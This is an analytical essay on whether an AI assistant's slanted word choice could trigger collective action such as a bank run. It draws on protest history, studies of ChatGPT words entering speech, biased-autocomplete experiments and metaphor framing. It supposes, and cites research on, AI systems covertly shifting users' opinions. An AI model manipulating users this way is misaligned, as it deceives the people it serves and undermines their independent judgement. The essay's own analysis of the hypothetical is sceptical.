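Suppose a million people each talk to an assistant that tends to call a bank "aggressive" rather than "ambitious". They all get the same slant, but none of them learns anything about the others. They are worse placed to act together than the children whose father took them aside one by one, because each child at least knew he had been told something. Most of these people will not have noticed the word, and they saw it on different days.

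*Common Knowledge on Networks* (Liddell and DeDeo, 2015) simulates a version of this problem. Under its strictest rule, adapted from a model of Chwe's, a person joins a risky hunt only if she belongs to a large enough group whose members are all in direct contact with each other, so that all of them can know who is willing. A million users of one assistant are connected to it, but these conversations don't connect them to each other, so the largest fully connected group is one user and the assistant. Chwe uses the same reasoning to explain why close-knit circles of friends seem good at organising, even though news travels faster through looser networks.

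Liddell and DeDeo also simulated agents they call egoists, who find out that enough of their neighbours are willing and assume that those neighbours know it too. An egoist may therefore turn up alone. Depositors who make this mistake could come to the bank without a public signal, and the experiments suggest that some people would. But they would still need a reason to come on the same day.

The conclusion would be weaker if users knew that everyone consults the same system. Chwe notes that a newspaper reader is aware of millions of fellow readers, and an anonymous letter would be more dangerous to the bank if it ended "We have sent this to every depositor". Similarly, a user who asks the assistant whether her bank is safe, and knows that the whole town is asking it too, could infer what her neighbours have heard and that they can infer the same about her. She would have to believe that they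 had asked at about the same time and that the assistant gives everyone much the same answer. She would also have to recognise the answer as a warning, but she is unlikely to notice a slight preference for one adjective over another, let alone expect her neighbours to have noticed it.

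## What supplied the target, the time and the trigger in real cases?

Besides distrust, a bank run needed a motive, a plan, an expectation that others would join, a target and a time. Real crowds have taken these from sources as different as a church timetable, a love song and a government ban.

### Leipzig, every Monday at five

In the early 1980s two young pastors in Leipzig, East Germany, began holding prayers for peace at St Nicholas Church on Monday evenings. Attending could end a career, and by the mid-1980s fewer than ten people came regularly, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Before the Fall* (2009). The pastors kept going, and by February 1988 the prayers drew 600 people, including environmentalists, conscientious objectors and people who had applied to leave the country. Uwe Schwabe, who had attended since 1984, thought Leipzig's advantage over Berlin and Dresden was having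 "this fixed point over years".

People all over East Germany had a motive to protest. They sometimes waited 15 years for a car and could not travel freely to the West. In May 1989 volunteers who watched the vote count showed that the authorities had falsified the local elections, and over the summer thousands of people fled through Hungary. Yet *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* (Lohmann, 1997) notes that the country had seen no mass demonstrations since 1953, when the regime violently put down a revolt by 500,000 people.

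On Monday 4 September 1989, Western television crews were in Leipzig for a trade fair. Protesters outside the church unfurled a banner demanding freedom to travel, the secret police tore it down, and millions of East Germans saw the scene on the news. Three weeks later, police blocked the roads from the church to the market, so the crowd went the other way, to what is now Augustusplatz. People waiting in the side streets joined in, and about 5,000 marched along the city's ring road, according to the Museum in der Runden Ecke's *September 25, 1989*. The police had helped to choose the square by blocking the way to the market. They blocked it again on 9 October, and Augustusplatz was already full when the crowd arrived.

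| Date | Approximate turnout |
|---|---|
| Mid-1980s | Fewer than 10 regulars at the prayers |
| February 1988 | 600 at the prayers |
| 25 September 1989 | 5,000 marching |
| 9 October | 70,000 |
| 16 October | 150,000 |
| 23 October | 300,000 |

The prayers supplied the time and a starting point. They also made it easy for each person to plan to attend, since anyone who worked in the centre could walk over at the end of the day. People could use each Monday's crowd to estimate how many would come the following Monday, and the news had a week to spread.

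The fixed date helped the authorities too. For 9 October they brought in 8,000 police, enough to handle about 20,000 protesters, and told hospitals to prepare extra beds. Far more people came than the authorities had planned for. The local commanders asked East Berlin for instructions, got no answer and withdrew. Anyone who marched on 16 October therefore faced a much smaller risk than those who had marched a week earlier.

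Lohmann (1994), in *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, studied 42 of these Monday demonstrations, which came in five cycles between 1989 and 1991. In her interpretation, the crowds revealed what people had privately known about the regime, and the regime could not survive once this was public. The demonstrations then slowly died out as there was less left to reveal.

In *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution*, Opp, Voss and Gern stress that no group organised the gathering of 9 October. Dale, in *East Germany 1989*, had the impression that members of opposition groups were considerably more likely than other people to attend, but he accepts that the extensive research by Opp's team suggests otherwise.

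The protests involved a good deal of organisation even without a central call. *Networks of Dissent* (Buggle, Deter and Lange, 2025) traces the careers of more than 1,600 Protestant pastors to find out which towns had pastors who knew each other, and compares these links with weekly records of protest in 645 towns. According to Berliner Zeitung's *Peaceful Revolution* (2025), a link to another town raised the chance of a protest in the following week by 4.9 percentage points, an increase of more than 60 per cent because protests were rare. Rebellious pastors might have chosen to live in rebellious towns, so the researchers used only links formed in first jobs, which the church usually assigned. They estimate that without the network there would have been 380 protests over ten weeks instead of 566, which means that about a third depended on people who knew and trusted one another.

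A much faster example occurred in East Berlin on 9 November. Günter Schabowski, a member of the ruling Politburo, said at a live televised press conference that, as far as he knew, the travel restrictions were ending immediately. Thousands of people went to the border crossings that night, and the overwhelmed guards let them through. Viewers had wanted to cross for years. They all learned from Schabowski's remark at the same time that they could, and the crossings were the only places to do it.

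### Two songs on Portuguese radio

The officers who overthrew Portugal's dictatorship in April 1974 had settled almost everything in advance. They wanted to end the wars the country had been fighting in its African colonies since 1961. They had also just seen a regiment act alone and fail. On 16 March it set off from Caldas da Rainha for Lisbon, found that no other unit had joined it, and turned back. The government arrested about 200 men.

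For the next attempt, Major Otelo Saraiva de Carvalho wrote a plan that gave each unit its own objective, such as a radio station, the airport or a ministry. The officers still needed to know that the operation was going ahead. At 10:55 pm on 24 April, a Lisbon station played "E Depois do Adeus", Portugal's entry in that month's Eurovision Song Contest, and the units got ready. Soon after midnight, another station played "Grândola, Vila Morena", and the units left their barracks. The regime surrendered on 25 April.

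The radio spared the officers the problem of the two generals, who could communicate only by messenger. An officer who heard the song knew that the others were listening for it and would know what it meant. Most other listeners heard an ordinary love song, so the signal could be public without warning the government. This worked only because the officers had already agreed on its meaning in private.

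Civilians had no part in the plan. The rebels asked them over the radio to stay at home, but once the news was out, thousands came into the streets to support the soldiers.

### Two million pledges and an empty desert

In June 2019 a young Californian, Matty Roberts, created a Facebook event as a joke, titled "Storm Area 51, They Can't Stop All of Us". He invited people to storm the secret US Air Force base in Nevada, which features in many stories about captured aliens, at three in the morning on 20 September. About two million people clicked to say they were going. Around 150 came to the gates at the appointed time, and none of them got in. A few thousand people at most attended festivals nearby.

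The event had almost everything the depositors lacked: an action, a target, a date and an hour, a public count of how many others had promised to come, and even a slogan about safety in numbers. But a pledge took one click and most people understood that it was a joke, so even two million pledges gave people little reason to expect others to show up. In Leipzig, 70,000 people marched on 9 October without any pledges.

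Few people had a serious motive either. The likely reward for reaching the fence was a funny story, and the Air Force had warned that it would protect the base. The result shows that a date and a target are not enough, even with enormous publicity. But because the base is in a remote desert, we can't tell how much of the shortfall came from distance and how much from a lack of motive or trust.

### Nepal's social media ban

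Young Nepalis had complained for years about corruption and a lack of jobs. In the weeks before September 2025, many posted under hashtags such as #NepoKids, contrasting the luxurious lives of politicians' children with their own. The posts spread widely but did not bring about mass protest.

On Thursday 4 September the government ordered a block on 26 social media platforms that had not registered under its rules, including Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and YouTube. On Monday 8 September thousands of people, some in school uniform, gathered at Maitighar in central Kathmandu and marched on parliament. Police opened fire, and 19 people died that day. The government lifted the ban the same night, but the next day larger crowds defied a curfew and set fire to parliament and other government buildings. Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned. More than 70 people died in the unrest.

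The ban gave people another motive, and anyone whose apps stopped working knew that their friends' apps had stopped too. It also narrowed down the time, because anyone who wanted to protest against it had a reason to do so that week. But organisers chose Maitighar and Monday morning. They included Hami Nepal, a youth group that used Instagram and the chat service Discord to tell people where to gather. Some people got round the block with software that disguised their location, and TikTok, which had registered, still worked.

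By Tuesday people were also reacting to the killings, so the ban alone did not bring down the government. The hashtags might also have led to action without the ban. Students in Bangladesh had helped overthrow their government a year earlier, which gave young Nepalis a recent reason to believe a protest could succeed.

After the resignation, tens of thousands of people on a Discord server debated who should lead the country, and Sushila Karki, a former chief justice, came out ahead in an informal poll there. She took office as interim prime minister on 12 September. By then, people in Nepal had used the internet to spread a complaint, to tell others where to meet, and to help a crowd with no leader settle on a name.

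### Complaints and directions

*Communication Technology and Protest* (Little, 2016) distinguishes two coordination problems, which gives a reason to treat a hashtag like #NepoKids differently from a message about where to gather. In political coordination, people decide whether to protest without knowing how many others dislike the regime enough to join. In tactical coordination, people who are willing to protest have to choose when, where and how without knowing what the others will choose.

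In his simplest model, a citizen protests if

*D* ≥ *k*/(*b* + *s*)

Here *D* is her best estimate of how unpopular the regime is, *k* is the general cost of protesting, *b* is how precisely she could already guess the others' plans, and *s* is the precision that news about those plans adds. The right-hand side is her average cost of protesting. It falls as her information improves, because she is less likely to go to the wrong place or at the wrong hour.

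Suppose *D* is 4, *k* is 6 and *b* is 1. With no news about the plans, protesting costs her 6 and she stays home. If a post about the time and place raises *s* to 2, the cost falls to 2 and she goes, although her opinion of the regime hasn't changed.

News about other people's opinions can work in either direction, because it may show that the regime is more popular than she thought. Say that such news typically moves her estimate by 2 points up or down, following a bell curve. The chance that she protests then changes as follows:

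| | No news about opinions | News about opinions |
|---|---|---|
| She doesn't know the plans (cost 6) | 0% | 16% |
| She knows the plans (cost 2) | 100% | 84% |

News about how discontented others are makes a potential protester more likely to turn out if she would otherwise have stayed at home, because only a surprise could change her mind, and less likely if she was already going. Little concludes that better information about logistics almost always increases protest, but that nobody can predict the effect of better information about discontent without knowing what it will reveal.

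This may explain why studies of political media seem to contradict each other. Little cites Kern and Hainmueller, who found that West German television did not make East Germans more pessimistic about their own regime. He also cites Yanagizawa-Drott, who found that violence during the Rwandan genocide was more intense in areas with better radio reception. Broadcasters there were urging people to kill, so the result is weak evidence about radio's usual effects.

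The basic model leaves out the possibility that the authorities will read the same directions and arrive first. It also assumes that a citizen is more eager to protest if she expects a larger crowd, which was not true of the students in the Hong Kong experiment.

### What Chinese censors removed

If directions are more dangerous to a government than complaints, a government that censors posts should delete the directions. King, Pan and Roberts collected millions of posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media services before censors could delete them, then checked which ones disappeared (*How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, 2013).

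They compared the share of posts that censors removed during sudden bursts of posting about a single event with the share they removed at other times. According to a summary of the study by Lantern, which makes software for getting round internet censorship, the share removed rose by an average of 27 percentage points when the event could bring people together for collective action. It fell by 1 point for events concerning government policy and by 4 for other news. During events that could lead to collective action, the censors removed about 80 per cent of posts, whether they criticised the state or supported it, compared with about 10 per cent for other topics.

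One burst of posts followed the arrest of the artist Ai Weiwei on 3 April 2011. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard team probes Chinese censorship of social media* reports that censorship rose sharply with it, and King attributes the rise to the potential for protests over the arrest. During another burst, censorship stayed at about the same level.

The removal of supportive posts is the most revealing result. A post defending the government during a protest lets readers know that the protest is happening, even though it does nothing to spread discontent.

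The study is evidence of what Chinese officials feared in 2011, but they could have been wrong about what causes protest. They may also have had other reasons to leave criticism alone. According to Little, complaints may be too common to remove easily, while calls to action are rarer and easier to find by keyword search. The central government can also use complaints to identify local officials who are doing a bad job. He warns against assuming that other governments face the same choice, since in some countries letting people air grievances could increase protest.

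### Dates that everyone already knows

Protesters who can't safely publish a date can use one that is already on the calendar. In 1989 dissidents used the anniversaries that communist governments had planned to celebrate, as Pfaff and Yang describe in their work on political commemorations in Eastern Europe and China. On 7 October, East Germany's 40th anniversary, thousands of people held a counter-rally in the streets of East Berlin during the official parade.

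Carter and Carter (2020), in *Focal Moments and Protests in Autocracies*, argue that shared dates matter most where organising openly is risky. In China, they found nearly 30 per cent more protests on the anniversaries of failed pro-democracy movements than on any other day. The protesters were also more likely to speak of rights, and the government was more likely to repress them. They found no similar pattern on other holidays, so having the day off probably doesn't explain the increase.

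A 30 per cent increase is real but modest. Freedom House, the American democracy organisation, logged 6,400 acts of dissent in China over two years, or about nine a day. At that rate, an anniversary would add two or three more. An anniversary also sets only the day, and a few extra protests in different cities are very different from one large crowd.

The police know the dates too. *Focal Points, Dissident Calendars, and Preemptive Repression* (Truex, 2019) attributes more than 20 per cent of detentions of Chinese dissidents between 1998 and 2014 to such events. These detentions tended to be shorter than others and relied less on formal criminal procedure, which suggests the police wanted people out of the way for a few days. Sensitive dates also vary by group, and Tibet has its own. The detentions continue, and petitioners and dissidents have told Radio Free Asia that the authorities put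 them under guard or house arrest up to two weeks before China's National Day. The police therefore prevent some protests by detaining the people who would have led them, so the Carters' 30 per cent may understate how much people would like to use these dates.

A stolen election gives people more to coordinate around than an anniversary does. Tucker's *Enough! Electoral Fraud, Collective Action Problems, and Post-Communist Colored Revolutions* starts with a citizen who has a serious grievance on an ordinary day. Challenging the regime is likely to do her serious harm and achieve nothing, so she puts up with the grievance. Fraud can change that calculation, because millions of people suffer the same wrong on the same day and know that the others have too. The cheated candidate can tell them where to gather, and they can demand something the government could grant at once, such as a recount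 or a new vote. Tucker uses this argument to interpret the revolutions that followed disputed elections in Serbia, Georgia, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan between 2000 and 2005.

But fraud often fails to have this effect. Brazhko (2014) points out in a master's thesis that rigged elections did not lead to revolution in other post-communist countries in similar circumstances. Georgia's youth movement, Kmara, and a campaign in Belarus, Hopits, both chose names meaning "enough", but the Georgian president fell in 2003 while the Belarusian president, Alexander Lukashenko, stayed in power. In East Germany, volunteers exposed the fraud in May 1989, but the mass demonstrations began only in September.

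### The uprisings that never happened

The East German election fraud is well known outside the country today because a revolution followed it. A historian who studies only uprisings can therefore overestimate how often such events trigger them. Suppose a scandal, a killing or a rigged vote came shortly before each of 20 uprisings. If there were 2,000 such events over the same period, 99 per cent of them were not followed by an uprising, and the historian would never have come across most of those.

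People can make the same mistake about social media. Little points out that observers notice countries where people use new technology to express anger at the government, and pay less attention where it reveals that the government is popular. Even in countries that do see protest, public anger may produce both the angry posts and the large crowds, without one causing the other. According to research he cites, only 30 per cent of the most-retweeted accounts during the 2011 protests in Cairo's Tahrir Square came from the city. Duck of Minerva (2014), a political science blog, concludes that studies of places already known for their protests will overestimate the effect of such posts.

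Asking participants afterwards doesn't solve the problem. Opp's team surveyed 1,300 people in Leipzig in late 1990, and a large percentage said they had believed their own actions would make a difference. Lohmann objects that they gave these answers after taking part in one of the most successful protests in history, and might have remembered their beliefs differently if it had failed.

She also uses a small model to show how little we may learn about people's motives from the outcome. Ten people can overthrow a regime if at least three of them take part, and success is worth 1 to each of them. Each person loses a random amount between 0 and 1 by taking part, and only she knows how much. If everyone correctly judges how likely she is to make the difference, there are three equilibria. In the first, nobody takes part. In the second, each person takes part with a probability of 3.6 per cent,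 and the revolt succeeds less than half a per cent of the time. In the third, that probability is 28 per cent, and the revolt succeeds 57 per cent of the time. The ten people want the regime gone equally badly in all three, but a historian who sees only the successes could easily conclude that those groups were angrier.

A fair test has to include the days and places where nothing happened. The Carters compared anniversaries with the rest of the calendar, and Buggle and colleagues included towns and weeks without protests. *Can You Hear Me Now?* (Christensen and Garfias, 2018) compared changes in protest between places that gained mobile phone coverage and places that did not, across the world from 2007 to 2014. Coverage raised the probability of a protest by more than half of its average level, and the effect was larger when the coverage connected a place to a greater share of the country's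 people. But people use phones to share both complaints and directions, so the estimate cannot separate the effect of learning that others are angry from that of learning where they will be.

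## How far can word choice move people?

Unlike a post giving the time and place of a protest, lexical steering has to work without openly telling readers what to do. A reader who sees a bank called "aggressive" when "ambitious" would also fit may start using the word herself, think worse of the bank, or take action. Researchers have studied all these effects, mostly in separate experiments, and the effect on vocabulary is by far the best established.

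### What podcasters picked up from ChatGPT

Early versions of ChatGPT used some words far more often than people did, most famously "delve". *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) measured this by giving human-written texts to OpenAI's models with instructions such as "Please polish this text". In one set of scientific abstracts, the odds of finding "delve" were about 380 times higher after revision by GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT.

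A rise in a word's use in writing would prove little about people's own vocabulary, because a writer can paste in a paragraph that contains "delve" without having chosen the word. The team turned to podcasts because people can't paste text into a live conversation. For the 2026 version of the study, they sampled 1.4 million English-language episodes published since 2017 and discarded monologues and anything that sounded scripted. That left 824,634 episodes, totaling 737,083 hours.

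The researchers estimated ChatGPT's effect on the use of "delve" with the synthetic-control method, which compares the word's actual popularity with an estimate of what it would have been without ChatGPT. They began with words that ChatGPT neither overuses nor underuses, left out close synonyms of "delve", and picked the 100 whose popularity had moved most like that of "delve" in the six years before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They then found the weighted mixture of those words that tracked "delve" most closely over the same six years. The mixture's popularity after the release serves as the estimate for "delve" without ChatGPT, and the gap between it and the word's actual popularity is the estimated effect.

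In science and technology podcasts, 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve" was about 44 per cent more common than predicted from its stand-in, with a 95% confidence interval of 22 to 63 per cent. The team repeated the procedure for each of the 100 comparison words, as if ChatGPT had favoured it, and none diverged as sharply from its own stand-in as "delve" did.

| Podcasts | "Delve" 13–18 months after release | "Delve" in the six months to April 2026 |
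|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| General sample | +9% | −35% |

The rise was less certain outside science and technology, and use fell slightly in sports podcasts. Use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024, then dropped below the level the stand-in predicted. By then the press and social media had made the word notorious as a sign of AI text. OpenAI's newer models also used it less, and GPT-5 removes it from abstracts more often than it adds it. Less exposure could explain a return to the old level, but a fall to 35 per cent below it looks more like deliberate avoidance. In the general sample, use of the word fell by much more than it had risen.

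Other words lasted better. Yakura and colleagues looked at the 36 word stems, out of 3,535, that ChatGPT favours most. After ChatGPT's release, 28 of them became more common in speech, 13 clearly so, while eight became less common, two of them clearly. At its peak, the typical word in this group was used about 50 per cent more than its stand-in. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have remained more common. To check whether use of these words was already accelerating, the team reran the analysis with 28 earlier dates in place of ChatGPT's release and found no acceleration at any of them.

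### Mug or cup

Podcasts can't show whether a speaker picked up a word from ChatGPT or from a colleague who had started using the word. Yakura and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which 496 people played a guessing game with a chatbot. In each of 12 rounds, the chatbot described one of six pictures, and the player guessed which one and then described that picture aloud. The researchers had secretly told the chatbot which of two synonyms to use for each of nine things in the pictures, such as "mug" or "cup", "fix" or "repair", and "glossy" or "shiny". They randomly assigned which synonyms each player got.

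Players used the chatbot's word 61 per cent of the time and the alternative 17 per cent. After three minutes of arithmetic and pattern puzzles, they described new pictures for an imaginary human partner, with no chatbot present, and used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent. When the researchers then showed them both words and asked which they preferred, they picked the chatbot's 63 per cent of the time. Only 15 of the 496 players had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

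This is good evidence that people can pick up a machine's words without realising it, but the test came minutes after the game. A shared vocabulary is also useful when two players are trying to identify the same picture, and switching from "cup" to "mug" doesn't require anyone to give up a belief. The experiment included no words like "aggressive", which a customer who admires her bank has a reason to resist.

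### A smaller sample and ordinary conversations

*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) seems to weaken the case for a large change in speech. The researchers compared episodes of 17 science and technology podcasts from before and after 2022, about 22 million words, and searched for 34 words typical of AI text. Only 20 occurred, and as a group they became about 23 per cent more common, while 87 synonyms hardly changed.

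Fourteen words became more common, five of them significantly, and six became less common, with significant falls for "realm" and "crucial". The rise in "align" may owe more to conversations about aligning AI with human values than to the way chatbots write.

Use of "delve" rose by 47 per cent, almost the same as in the larger study, but the increase was not statistically significant. The word is so rare in speech that the count went from roughly 30 to 50, in about 11 million words each time. At 150 words a minute, a listener would hear one extra "delve" in about 80 hours of talk.

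Anderson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the change. Many of the words AI uses unusually often were already spreading before 2022, so the models may have amplified a trend that people had started. The larger study's stand-ins and earlier dates address this objection better than a simple before-and-after comparison can. The smaller sample also depends heavily on Lex Fridman's podcast, which supplied about a fifth of its words before 2022 and nearly a third afterwards. Yakura and colleagues found much the same rise in "delve" when they left out the channels that used it most.

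People also tend to adopt each other's words in ordinary conversation. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) used real ChatGPT transcripts in eight languages to test whether they do this more with a chatbot. One test measured how much more likely a person was to use each of 100 common nouns when replying to a message that contained it than when replying to messages in general. In English the difference averaged 14 percentage points, compared with 10 to 13 points in two collections of conversations between people, so users seem to copy ChatGPT about as much as they copy other people. Part of the effect in both cases must come from people staying on the subject.

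ChatGPT adapted to its users far more than they adapted to it, with a difference of 44 points on the same measure. This makes it harder to steer users through word choice. If a customer keeps calling her bank's lending "ambitious", the system will tend to use "ambitious" too, unless someone has trained it to stick to its own word.

Blevins measured how people adapted from one message to the next in conversations of at most ten exchanges, not whether their vocabulary changed lastingly. People copied a chatbot no more than they copy a friend, but this is only partly reassuring because a chatbot can talk to a billion people.

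### Autocomplete with opinions

The spread of "delve" and "mug" isn't evidence that attitudes change, because neither word expresses an opinion. Better evidence comes from experiments with autocomplete, software that offers to finish a sentence while someone is typing it. In an early one, Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that people whose AI assistant was biased toward one answer were twice as likely to write a paragraph supporting that answer as people who wrote without AI, and significantly more likely to say they believed it.

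Jakesch then worked with Sterling Williams-Ceci and others on *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. It reports two experiments with 2,582 participants in total. Dolan (2026) describes both in detail in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

In one experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised tests in education. Some wrote alone. Others used an assistant that the researchers had set up to favour testing, and could accept its suggestions by pressing the tab key. Another group read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing. On a five-point scale, people who used the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than people who wrote alone, and the list had a weaker effect.

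About 30 per cent of the people who had the assistant accepted none of its suggestions, but their opinions shifted too. This is surprising, because one would expect people who turn down arguments for testing to dislike it.

The other experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who used a biased assistant moved towards its position, while the control group did not move. The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards, but neither message reduced the shift. About three-quarters of those who had the assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

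Awareness therefore seems to have had less effect here than it did on the use of "delve". People can stop using a word once they learn that it sounds like a machine, but an argument may be harder to disregard once they have read it, especially if it seems good.

Those arguments are the main reason to be careful about applying the result to lexical steering. In an example from Science News, a participant began an essay on the death penalty with "In my view", and the assistant suggested continuing that it should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment's ban on cruel and unusual punishment. Suggestions in the testing experiment ran to about 24 words, enough for a conclusion and a reason. An assistant that only preferred "aggressive" to "ambitious" would supply neither, and would presumably shift opinions much less than half a point.

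Part of the result might carry over to single words. If the same arguments had less effect as a list, then some of the influence came from writing with the assistant. People may have adjusted their opinions to match what they had just written, inferred their opinions from their own essays, or simply had the assistant's side of the question fresh in mind. Either of the first two explanations could also apply to a customer who lets the software write "aggressive" in her own letter about the bank, because she has put her name to that judgement. But the experiments did not test single words and were not designed to distinguish between these explanations.

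They also measured opinions only in the short term. Naaman thinks the effect could still matter in an election, because "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania" to change the result. But a shift in opinion on one issue would have to last until polling day, and even then it might not change a vote.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

Metaphor experiments come closer to lexical steering because some change only one word and keep the facts the same. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) had people read a paragraph about rising crime in the fictional city of Addison and say what the city should do. One version opened with "Crime is a beast ravaging the city of Addison", and the other replaced "beast" with "virus". Readers of the beast version leaned more towards catching and jailing criminals, while readers of the virus version leaned more towards dealing with causes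 such as poverty and poor schooling. These differences were larger than those between Democrats and Republicans.

Asked which part of the text had influenced them most, people generally pointed to the crime statistics, which were identical in both versions. In *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, a 2013 follow-up by the same pair, people chose from a list of policies instead of proposing their own. The metaphor affected even those who couldn't remember which one they had read.

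Two of the 2011 experiments found no effect, and they show that a word's influence depends on where it appears. In one, people gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read the paragraph without the metaphor. Their proposals did not differ, so the word had no detectable influence unless it described crime. In the other, the metaphor came in the last sentence instead of the first, and it made no difference to what people wanted to find out about the city's problem. Thibodeau and Boroditsky conclude that a metaphor works by shaping how people interpret what they read next. On this account, a system that put a loaded word after the facts would not influence readers with it.

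Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, doubted that one word alone explained the results of even the successful experiments. The rest of the paragraph that participants read describes a city whose "defense systems have weakened" and which must "regain its strength", which reinforces both the beast and virus metaphors. They wrote a version without those phrases, added a neutral opening, "Crime is a problem", and in two of their four experiments asked people's opinions both before and after reading.

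None of the four experiments found an effect of the metaphor. Reading about crime made people keener on enforcement whichever word the text used, including "problem". The first three experiments, one in the Netherlands and two in the United States, had about a 95 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect but less than a 30 per cent chance of detecting a small one, so Steen and colleagues made the fourth large enough to look for a small effect.

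In *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) used new surveys and two further experiments to re-examine whether metaphors influence people's opinions on crime. They found that public opinion had shifted since the earlier work, but the metaphors still influenced people's answers. They stress that such experiments need up-to-date measurements of what people already think. If they are right, an effect of this kind is real but easy to miss when background opinion changes.

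Brugman, Burgers and Vis (2019) combined many experiments in *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* and also found an effect: metaphors in political texts influenced beliefs and attitudes compared with literal wording. The influence was larger in experiments that varied a whole metaphorical concept than in those that varied metaphorical words.

An older review, Sopory and Dillard's *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor* (2002), found that metaphorical messages changed attitudes more than literal ones, with an average correlation of 0.07. If half of all readers favour a policy, that means 53.5 per cent support among those who read the metaphor and 46.5 per cent among those who read the literal version. The correlation was highest, at 0.42 (71 against 29 per cent), when a single new metaphor for a familiar subject came early in the message. A campaign that repeated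 one loaded word for years would lose the advantage of novelty almost at once.

### "To vote" and "to be a voter"

These figures allow a rough guess at how much a word might change behaviour by changing attitudes. A correlation of 0.07 corresponds to a shift in attitude of about 0.14 standard deviations. If the average correlation of 0.38 between attitudes and behaviour in Kraus's review were entirely due to attitudes causing behaviour, that shift would move behaviour by about 0.05 standard deviations, enough to raise the share of people doing something from 50 to 52 per cent. With the correlation of 0.13 that he found between general attitudes and specific acts, the share would rise to 50.7 per cent. Both guesses are generous, because attitudes may not explain the whole correlation, the effect may fade, and a metaphor is usually more vivid than a slanted synonym.

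The best-known experiments on wording and real behaviour reported a far larger effect. In *Motivating Voter Turnout by Invoking the Self*, Bryan, Walton and colleagues (2011) gave registered voters a short survey the day before an election or that morning. Some were asked how important it was to them "to vote", and others how important it was "to be a voter". The researchers expected the noun to work better because it makes voting a matter of what kind of person one is. They then checked public records to see who had voted.

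In California in 2008, 95.5 per cent of the "voter" group turned out, compared with 81.8 per cent of the "vote" group. In New Jersey a year later, the figures were 89.9 and 79.0 per cent. Both experiments were small: California's had 88 people, so if the two groups were equal in size, the difference was six voters. New Jersey's had 214, and by the standard formula the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 1 to 21 percentage points.

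Gerber, Huber and colleagues (2016) repeated the comparison on a much larger scale during American primary elections, in *A Field Experiment Shows That Subtle Linguistic Cues Might Not Affect Voter Behavior*. They found almost no difference between the noun and the verb. They also tried a much shorter, ordinary message encouraging people to vote, and estimated that it raised turnout more than either version of the survey. This advantage for an open request fits the success of the chatbots that asked people to sign petitions and give to charity.

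Bryan, Walton and Dweck replied that the new experiment did not fairly replicate theirs. They argued that primaries attract little attention, so being a voter in one may not feel like much of an achievement, and the noun "voter" can motivate people only if they value that identity. Gerber's team answered that differences in context were unlikely to explain the result. In 2019 Bryan and two other colleagues returned to the dispute, arguing that replicators' choices about design and analysis can make a real effect disappear.

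The reply is reasonable, since psychological effects often depend on the setting. But if it is right, the effect is less useful to anyone hoping to steer a population, because the same word would work in one election and fail in another. A null result also doesn't rule out effects as small as the 0.7 or 2 points in the rough guess. Reliably detecting a one-point difference in turnout would take about 40,000 people in each group.

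Even if the original result is right, the noun didn't produce it alone. It helped a good deal that the survey was about a particular election at most a day away.

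## Can word choice supply a target, a time and a trigger?

The voters who answered a survey about being "a voter" already knew what to do, where to go and on which day, because the election set all three. Depositors who might start a bank run have no such timetable, and they need a motive, a personal plan, a common target, a common time and an expectation that enough others will act. Lexical steering would have to supply these by favouring some words over others.

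### A motive and a plan

Word choice can supply part of a motive, which is the first requirement. An assistant that keeps calling a bank "aggressive" may lead a depositor to think she stands to lose more by leaving her savings there. The effect is probably small, since even under generous assumptions the share of people who act changed by about two percentage points. It also depends on facts that wording can't alter, such as whether the government guarantees her savings.

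A preference for one adjective over another leaves open when, where and how a depositor should withdraw her money. If she asks how to move her savings and the assistant writes "this week" instead of "soon", she may well make a plan, but "this week" and "soon" aren't synonyms. The assistant has advised her to act by a certain time, and she can see that advice and refuse it.

A study of German organ donation campaigns suggests how much it can help to give people a practical means of acting. *Effectiveness of Organ Donation Information Campaigns in Germany* found that the campaigns had increased people's knowledge only very slightly, although more people now held a donor card. The researchers think the most likely explanation is that the leaflets came with a card to fill in, though they admit that any explanation is speculative.

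### Twenty-nine bits

A target and a time are pieces of information, so we can calculate how much text it takes to specify them. Suppose a campaigner wants to pick out one of 1,000 targets, one of 50 acts, one of 365 days and one of 24 hours. That makes 438 million combinations. Information theory measures such choices in bits. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely options, two bits settle a choice among four, and in general *n* options take log₂ *n* bits. The campaigner needs

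log₂ 1,000 + log₂ 50 + log₂ 365 + log₂ 24 ≈ 10.0 + 5.6 + 8.5 + 4.6 ≈ 29 bits

Twenty-nine bits is very little information. *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (Coupé, Oh and colleagues, 2019) estimated that people convey about 39 bits a second in speech, whichever language they use. CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* reports that the 17 languages in the study carry between five and eight bits per syllable, so 29 bits would fit into four to six syllables. An ordinary sentence is less compact, but "Picket the High Street bank at nine on the third of June" still takes only two or three seconds to say.

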